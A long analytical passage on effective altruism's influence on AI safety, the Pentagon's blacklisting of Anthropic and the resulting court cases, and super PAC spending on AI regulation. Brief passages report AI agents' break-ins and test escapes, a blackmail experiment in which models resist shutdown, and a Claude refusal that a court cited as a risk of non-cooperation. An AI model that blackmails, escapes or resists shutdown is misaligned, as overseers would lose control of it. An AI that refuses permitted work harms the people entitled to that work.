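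The claim about future people fits the movement's largest funder better than its members. In another 2024 survey, of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61% wanted the movement's resources spent on the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) calculates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, awarded about $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of this, or 58%, went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

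Jacobin took these figures from an online database of EA grants, and they cover one funder in one year. They are many times higher than the unofficial estimate of $50 million for Coefficient's AI safety spending in 2024, so either its spending rose enormously or the two sources count different things. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years, which is hard to reconcile with Jacobin's figures. His claim may be true of the whole movement since it began, especially if one counts donations through GiveWell, but in 2025 Coefficient gave more than three times as much to long-term risk as to global health.

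However, spending on AI safety doesn't always put hypothetical people first. Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate is for a catastrophe within about ten years, and most of the people who would die in it are already alive.

### Which organisations belong to the movement

EA has no membership list for AI safety organisations, so the second premise needs a definition of membership. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that EA has no leader, even if that means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

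Redwood Research would count as an EA organisation on most definitions based on funding, because it received a large grant from Coefficient. METR's founder once started an EA student society, but METR also received money through TED's Audacious Project, which has no particular connection to EA. Encode is connected to EA through its donors. Yáñez-Richards names one of them, Jaan Tallinn, among EA's patrons, but accepting his money doesn't commit Encode's staff to his ethics.

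The premise is weaker for people who only sign public warnings. Encode helped organise the employees' letter of July 2026, but its funding is very weak evidence of what the 1,100 signatories believe. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly agreed with Amodei's call in September. Steve Bannon, who appeared alongside Jacob Coxon, would be an unlikely member of a left-leaning movement that favours spending more on people in other countries.

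These people could still have got the idea from effective altruists, since OpenAI and Musk both had early links to safety organisations and their funders. The clearest evidence that someone can fear AI without EA comes from before EA existed. I. J. Good made his argument in 1965, and Singer mentions that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned in the 1950s that machines might displace humans.

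Effective altruists did a great deal to spread the idea of AI safety, and the administration is right that they helped to make the subject respectable. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference in New York, said that without those pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today, though he may be exaggerating.

### Whether the fear depends on the values

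How likely an AI system is to escape from a test environment doesn't depend on a person's ethics, but how much society should give up to prevent it is a question of values. Michael treats views on both questions as products of the same ideology.

People don't need to share EA's unusual values, such as concern for shrimp or unborn generations, to think it is worth spending a lot of money to prevent AI from killing everyone. If AI had a 1% chance of doing so, the expected loss would be 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Even a politician who cared only about Americans would expect to lose more than 3 million of them.

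If the probability of extinction were one in a billion, the expected loss among people now alive would be eight lives, and the same money would do more good spent on bed nets. But if extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, the expected loss would be about 100,000 lives, and preventing extinction could look like the better investment again. The Economist's editorial objects to this kind of reasoning, in which extinction is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the needs of people who are suffering today.

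The third premise has some force against someone who concedes that catastrophe is extremely unlikely but wants to spend billions preventing it anyway. Most of the people Trump was answering in September, though, thought the danger was substantial and close. To rebut them, he would need reasons to think their estimates are too high, and the memo's complaints about veganism and abortion are not such reasons.

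### When a source's beliefs are evidence

The fourth step of the argument against EA commits the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. It infers that a fear is false from the fear's origin. A claim from an unreliable source can still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming about a snake biting its own tail, and other chemists confirmed the structure by experiment. The Economist's editorial complains that critics of AI doom find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball".

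A source's beliefs, like its financial interests, matter most when other people can't check its claims. Anyone with access to the logs of the Hugging Face break-in can compare them with what METR and Redwood reported. But Hubinger's 10% estimate rests largely on his judgement, so it is reasonable to ask how he and his colleagues formed their views.

One possible distortion comes from how organisations choose their staff. If a research group hired only people who already put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, a survey of its employees would find them all worried, even if their research had taught them nothing. Knowing how many had changed their minds after joining, and in which direction, would be more informative. Brandes, for example, told AFP that he had been sceptical when AI became a major EA cause and found it "a little bit off-putting", but later decided he had been "totally wrong".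 Either the evidence or the company of people who already held that view may have convinced him.

Shared assumptions can also make several studies less independent than they look. If three groups all assume that a capable AI system will resist being shut down, they may all design tests that leave it few options except to resist, as in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Their results would then agree partly because their tests were similar. A critic could check this by running the same models in scenarios designed by researchers who expect them to behave well.

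Groupthink occurs when people keep quiet about their doubts because the group values agreement. In its editorial, The Economist credits effective altruists with debating almost anything, which should help. But it also says they enjoy counterintuitive conclusions, and a group that admires surprising arguments may be slow to notice when one is wrong.

The editorial adds that effective altruists were repeatedly right about how fast AI would progress, and that many recent accidents resemble scenarios they described on their blogs years ago. A fair test of their credibility would count these successes along with their failed predictions, because their forecasting record is much more relevant to AI risk than their opinions about shrimp.

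The administration's own motives should be treated the same way. Forlini writes that officials feared losing ground to China and sinking a stock market that depends on AI shares. Those fears explain why Trump might want the danger to be a hoax, but they aren't evidence that the danger is real or that his argument about China is wrong.

### Critics outside the administration

Many people attacked EA long before the Defense Department did, often for better reasons. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary, 2021) criticises the movement's consequentialism (the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong) from a tradition that includes the philosophers Iris Murdoch and Elizabeth Anscombe. Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic, told AP (*Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*) that a children's theatre in a small rural community might change its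 members' lives in ways that a cost-effectiveness figure would not measure. She also objects to "earning to give", the idea that a high-paid job in almost any industry is fine if the money goes to good causes, because the industry may be creating the problems that the charities try to solve.

Critics on the left care more about power. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced EA because it justified an oligarchy they already wanted. Jacobin argues that EA's founding principles now matter less than supporting a small, privileged community through fellowships, conferences and think tanks. It also argues that AI safety fails EA's own tests for a good cause, because the problem isn't tractable when nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and is hardly neglected with Anthropic going public in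 November at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

The point about tractability is a serious challenge to funders such as Coefficient. The point about neglect is weaker, because investors value Anthropic for the products it may sell, and a trillion-dollar company can still spend too little on safety. Jacobin's best observation is that some safety research has made AI more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers was supposed to help align them with human wishes, but it also made them much better products.

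Some AI ethics scholars blame EA for the AI race. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group it with transhumanism, longtermism and several related ideologies, which they trace partly to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the ambition to build a machine with general intelligence and the fear of it come from the same set of ideas, which would mean that Sacks and Amodei share some intellectual roots.

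Some critics on the right also object to EA for reasons unrelated to AI. Hot Air's *Do Altruists Make the World a Better Place?* (2026) attacks EA as one more case of rich people's good intentions going wrong, and cites the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar's remark that good judgement matters more than moral ambition.

The Economist's editorial comes closest to Sankar's argument. The Economist notes that Lenin thought intellectuals understood the workers' interests better than the workers did, and worries that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with powerful AI. That is a fair warning about a company that builds such systems, but it fits Encode badly. Encode asks legislators to pass laws, which elected officials can reject, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. Voters also routinely let experts restrict what drug companies and airlines may do, so giving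 experts a similar role in AI would not in itself be Leninist.

These critics share the memo's view of effective altruists as an unrepresentative group with a lot of money, too much faith in calculation and too much influence over everyone else's future. But most of them don't share its conclusion, and none of their objections gives a government a reason to leave AI companies alone. The Economist's editorial says that effective altruists "have a point" about the technology's risks, and Jacobin leaves open how important AI safety is. Gebru wants companies to answer for the harm their products do, which would mean more regulation than Sacks wants.

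### How effective altruists replied

Singer, whom the memo calls EA's philosophical guide, said the memo exaggerated his importance and dug up his most controversial opinions on other subjects without explaining his reasons for them or showing that they had influenced the movement. He is an awkward target for an attack on doomers, since he has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. But he thinks controlling AI is no longer a distant concern, and he is alarmed that Trump has made a partisan weapon of it.

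In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, published on 20 October, Singer (2026) rejected "bad faith attacks" from an administration that had cut foreign aid, and wrote that people who attack effective altruists reveal more about themselves than about their targets. He too is judging an argument by the people who make it, though readers may agree with him about foreign aid. His better reply is that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not follow human wishes, and that recent break-ins by AI agents have proved them right.

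Robinson was more conciliatory, telling AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement should explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity and said EA was growing again after the difficult years that followed Bankman-Fried's fraud.

Singer and Robinson don't quite agree about what EA has become. In a later interview with AP, Singer called it a "complete mischaracterization" to equate the movement with AI safety, which he said isn't its "majority element". Robinson also denies that EA is AI safety, but concedes that AI safety gets "the most emphasis right now". Robinson's description fits Coefficient's 2025 grants better than Singer's does. Singer acknowledges that effective altruists have become much more worried about AI since the 2024 survey.

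### Anthropic's distance from the movement

Anthropic's leaders responded to being associated with EA mainly by denying that the label described them, and had begun doing so well before the memo. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude, said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also told interviewers that he isn't a member of the EA movement.

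The denials may well be true as statements about what these people call themselves, but the company's history makes Askell's description harder to accept. Its early staff and funders had deep EA ties, and Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million in 2022. Karnofsky, still a leading advocate of EA, now works there.

There are innocent reasons for Anthropic's distance from effective altruism. People leave movements or change their minds, and after Bankman-Fried's conviction any company would have wanted to avoid the label. Building some of the world's most powerful models also put Anthropic at odds with many effective altruists, who think that making AI more capable is the opposite of making it safe. But money and people from effective altruism helped to create Anthropic, whatever its leaders believe now.

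The memo errs in the other direction when it places Dario Amodei at the foundation of EA. Toby Ord and William MacAskill started the movement. AFP's description of Amodei as a key figure in its early days is more defensible, but it doesn't show that he wrote his September essay out of loyalty to EA. The best support for that claim comes from Singer, who defends EA. He wrote in October that effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for slower development, and he linked to Amodei's essay. Michael had said much the same on Fox News, in less friendly words.

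## When the critic holds government power

Emil Michael was giving an opinion, as American officials are free to do, when he told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a dystopian ideology. Six months earlier, he had exercised public power by writing a four-page memo that the Pentagon used to justify excluding Anthropic from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged this in court.

### When criticism becomes coercion

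The First Amendment prohibits the US government from punishing people for their views, but it lets officials argue with them. An official can call a charity's research worthless or advise donors to give elsewhere. But he breaks the law if he uses or threatens to use his power against the charity because of what it said.

Someone who accuses the government of retaliation must show that her speech was protected, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test to Anthropic's case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

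Officials can also silence critics by pressuring the businesses those critics depend on. The leading case is National Rifle Association v. Vullo, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. Maria Vullo regulated banks and insurers in New York. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she publicly urged them to reconsider their links with the NRA, the gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated breaches if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held that the alleged conduct would violate the First Amendment, but they did not decide whether it had occurred.

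Judges tell persuasion from a threat by looking at an official's wording and tone, whether she has authority over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. David Sacks had no power as White House czar to fine METR or revoke Encode's tax status, so his posts about "doomers" are fairly easy to classify as opinion. The same words from the head of the tax service would sound more like a warning.

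The government has more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. In those cases, courts weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's need to get its work done, and an agency may drop a supplier for reasons that would not justify a fine. Much of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon was therefore about whether the Pentagon had acted as a customer.

### The contract and the deadline

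American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military typed into Claude. The Pentagon knew about the limits when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

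In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not been written for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

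The two sides met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the new term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

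### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon had a serious argument, because elected leaders, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit, which is hard to imagine working in a war.

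In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that when the military depends on an AI supplier, the supplier creates uncertainty by keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

Anthropic denied that it wanted to run military operations. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer told judges in May that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it.

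The Pentagon was entitled to insist on "all lawful uses" and Anthropic to refuse, so simply ending the contract would have let both sides have their way. Lin agreed that the department could choose its own supplier. The lawsuits concerned the department's other actions.

### The measures against Anthropic

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

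A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted the joke about "defective altruism" on X and accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". In the same post, he announced the supply chain designation and barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The remarks about effective altruism would have been an opinion on their own, but they became evidence of Hegseth's motive because he made them in a post that also ordered a punishment.

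Other agencies obeyed quickly, including many with no role in defence. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed within a week. Hegseth did not sign the formal designations until 3 March, the day after Michael finished the memo justifying them. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

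Hegseth used two statutes. Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. Section 4713 of the public contracts laws covers similar acts by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stayed in force.

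### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. It challenged most of the measures in California, but filed its section 4713 challenge in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress requires those challenges to start there.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued |
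| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation before hearing the case |
| 27 August | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the block permanent |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

Lin suggested in the March ruling that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

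In August Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The limits on Claude had been in force for two years, yet nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also retreated from the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Government lawyers did not dispute evidence that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it.

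The government argued that contract negotiations were not protected speech. Lin cited Vullo because the Supreme Court had refused in that case to treat pressure on business relationships as outside the First Amendment. She also thought the Pentagon had gone well beyond ending a contract, as a customer can, because Hegseth had told thousands of other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

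Lin found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it. But she rejected a separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different conclusion about many of the same events. Its majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation.

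Lin had examined two similar incidents and found little of substance in either. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, but Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

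The majority also put more weight on the model's training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that it was enough for them that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. They did not need to find that the company was hostile, because section 4713 refers to "any person". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

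The wording of the statutes explains why one designation survived and the other did not, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the section 4713 order followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Lin was also judging two angry social media posts, which may have made retaliation easier to see. The government's best evidence is that Anthropic had warned about AI for years and still received military work, and that the measures came only when it refused the new term. But the refusal and Amodei's public statement came at almost the same time, and the memo included complaints about both, so it is difficult to accept that his public criticism played no part.

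The courts also viewed the harm differently. In April the D.C. Circuit said Anthropic had not shown that the designation chilled its speech during the case, MeriTalk reported. That was a reason to deny emergency relief, but the test for retaliation is whether the action would deter an ordinary speaker. Anthropic has billions of dollars and several law firms, so its willingness to carry on is weak evidence of how a small contractor would react. In California, 38 people who worked for AI companies told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

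Even some of Anthropic's opponents on regulation took its side. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants Congress to override state AI laws, joined a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). The association's members also sell technology to the government and could face the same treatment.

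### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

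By late November, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in the other. The California injunction protected it from Trump's order to civilian agencies and from Hegseth's ban on doing business with military contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted in August that the government would appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case. The Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own contracts under section 4713. According to Mondaq, contractors had to remove Claude only if a contracting officer told them to in writing.

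The government's other dealings with Anthropic are hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was a security threat. Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials in April. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use the model.

### Tax inquiries and claims of Chinese money

A government that wanted to hurt AI safety organisations would probably target their tax exemption first, because many depend on it and most don't depend on Pentagon contracts.

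In September 2026, Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee asked whether the Treasury was planning to use its power over tax exemptions against left-leaning groups. Their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) cites a New York Post report that officials close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking exemptions. The officials reportedly wanted to finish "a good chunk of the crackdown" before the midterm elections. Federal law forbids senior executive officials from asking the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer, and violations carry a penalty of up to five years in prison.

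The letter names three reported targets, the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, none of which is an AI safety organisation. The Post also described other "anti-corporate" groups as possible targets, a label that could cover a nonprofit that campaigns against OpenAI. The letter contains questions about a newspaper report and does not prove that the plan exists. Frank Bisignano, the head of the tax service, had told the committee earlier in the year that the service had "never" acted on Trump's statements about his political opponents.

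Two Republican committee chairmen asked the same officials for a separate investigation. RedState, a conservative news site, reports that Jason Smith and John Moolenaar wrote to Bessent and Bisignano on 22 September about opposition to data centres. The chairmen wanted to know whether tax-exempt groups had served foreign interests and whether intermediaries had hidden foreign money. They said a network linked to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai, had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups.

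The groups RedState mentions include The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental, which received subpoenas in July after refusing to give documents to a committee. The chairmen also cited a report linking the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 campaigns against data centres in 14 states. RedState's account of the letter does not mention any AI safety organisation.

OpenAI said in June that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that supported covert campaigns about American AI policy. One cluster produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. X later found about 200,000 suspected fake Chinese accounts, but only about 200 of them were posting about data centres. OpenAI said the operators had exploited existing disputes, and it did not describe ordinary opposition as foreign-directed.

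This is weak evidence about groups like METR or Encode, which work on different problems from residents worried about their electricity bills. Trump blurred the distinction in September when he spoke of one conspiracy against both AI and data centres. Some large donors to AI safety do come from abroad, such as the Estonian Jaan Tallinn and the Russian-born Canadian Vitalik Buterin, but their origins don't suggest that they act for a foreign government. To show Chinese backing, a critic would need to trace a payment or instructions to a Chinese source. Public First Action refuses to name its donors, which leaves room for suspicion but is not evidence that any of them are Chinese.

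Members of Congress have also looked at AI safety funding directly. In 2024, for example, Ted Cruz wrote to RAND about Open Philanthropy's grants, although he was then in the Senate minority and could not have issued a subpoena on his own.

### Speech, power and court rulings

| Act | Speech or public power | Ruling in Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks's posts about Anthropic and "doomers" | Speech | None |
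| The memes and memo of September 2026 | Speech | None |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Public power | Unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Public power, used through third parties | Unlawful retaliation |
| Section 3252 designation | Public power | Unlawful retaliation, and outside the statute |
| Section 4713 designation | Public power | Lawful; rehearing requested |
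| House subpoenas to three groups in the Singham inquiry | Public power | None |
| House chairmen's request for a tax investigation | A request to officials who hold the power | None |
| Reported Treasury plan to revoke tax exemptions | Public power, if officials carried it out | None |

The Defense Department's "Americanism, not effective altruism" picture is the hardest of these to classify. It contained no threat or order, but the department posted it less than seven months after its secretary had attacked effective altruism in the post that cut Anthropic off from military contractors. A charity with no government business could ignore the picture, but a company hoping for a Pentagon contract might reasonably decide to keep quiet about AI safety.

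## Election spending for and against AI regulation

Rich critics outside government can threaten the careers of legislators who want to regulate AI, although they can't blacklist a company. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million for the 2026 midterms. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes a Washington Post report that the group wanted "to quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity.

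### How an attack on one sponsor deters others

The model for this spending came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake aimed to punish candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked and give money to possible allies in both parties. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, says Leading the Future explicitly copied Fairshake and shares a strategist with it.

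A group opposed to AI regulation can target a legislator who has sponsored it, spending so much against her that politicians elsewhere hear about it. If she loses, they may decide that sponsoring a similar bill is too risky, even if the money didn't affect the result. Because voters may like the bill, the group has reason to attack her over something else in its advertisements, as long as other politicians know its real motive.

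The threat works best when few legislators sponsor AI bills. A group with $100 million can afford ten campaigns at $10 million each. It can attack every sponsor if there are five, but if there are a hundred, each has only a one-in-ten chance of becoming a target.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for technology regulation, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Leading the Future promises to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake America in AI, "and those who support that agenda".

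### Leading the Future's donors and suppliers

Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, who has long worked for Democrats, run the network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Other donors include the investor Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Federal contractors may not spend money on elections, but Transformer found that the AI company Perplexity, a federal contractor, had given $100,000 through a legally separate entity.

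The Leading the Future network wants a single set of light national rules to override state AI laws. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. A newer super PAC, Building the Future, promotes data centres. The network also funds the nonprofit Build American AI, whose contractors ran some of the covert online campaigns of 2026.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. But the main committee had declared receipts of only about $76 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Élections américaines : l'IA finance la bataille des règles*. Some of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, which doesn't have to report its donors, and some may be unfulfilled pledges. Brockman, for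 example, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

The filings contain less detail about where the money went. American Mission has reported spending $17.4 million since December through a Delaware company, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big has spent $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered advertising, media placement and consulting. These figures come from the Intercept's investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarises. The two sums total $38.7 million, though the Intercept gives the total only as over $30 million.

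In May, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that two companies might be hiding the real suppliers of AI super PACs. It argued that super PACs must disclose which consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay. Both companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. The commission hasn't had enough members to rule on the complaint, so nobody has established that the arrangement broke the law.

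Voters can therefore see who funds Leading the Future's super PACs but not which suppliers work for them. With those names, voters might learn, for example, whether the vendor that used the fake news site also made campaign advertisements.

### OpenAI's role

OpenAI said in a statement on 1 June 2026 that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argues that the statement left out important facts.

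Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up Leading the Future. People in AI policy circles believe he also chose Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start but had no current involvement. According to Obsolete, Lehane had earlier organised the crypto industry's super PAC.

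Transformer also quoted the texts in which Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder. He wrote on 3 May that OpenAI was "just one" of four funders. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made every decision.

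Leamer should know who funds his organisation, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, who gave money to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI. The super PACs' filings are consistent with OpenAI's denial, but the nonprofit's donors are secret, so outsiders can't check the rest of it. Leamer's remark that the funders "have a say" is harder to dismiss, though he was describing conversations he apparently didn't take part in.

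It is also unclear why the network later supported some state AI regulation. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, and Build American AI endorsed it soon afterwards, once it had passed. Leading the Future also endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions against one of its authors. Andreessen Horowitz has long opposed such state laws, so OpenAI's change of policy may have influenced the network, but the network's leaders could also have noticed that regulation was popular.

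OpenAI's statement condemned astroturfing. Transformer reported that, within days, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind the anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and The Midas Project had exposed. Even if OpenAI had no control over the network, it was still taking some of the blame for the network's conduct.

OpenAI may also have gained some of Leading the Future's influence. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices often say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. A legislator who believes OpenAI holds those positions may fear offending it, even if nobody at the company has approved any of Leading the Future's advertisements.

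### Public First

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead its party committees. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the affiliated nonprofit whose donors apart from Anthropic are mostly secret, gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period.

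Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two networks' backers as one small group of AI donors who had together given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by September. That fairly describes where the money comes from, but the two networks want opposite things from Congress.

Public First supported several candidates who had already worked on AI policy, including Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who were architects of major AI laws in Colorado and California. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener. It also spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. Its largest sum by far went to a candidate in Manhattan.

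### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged to spend millions against him when he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

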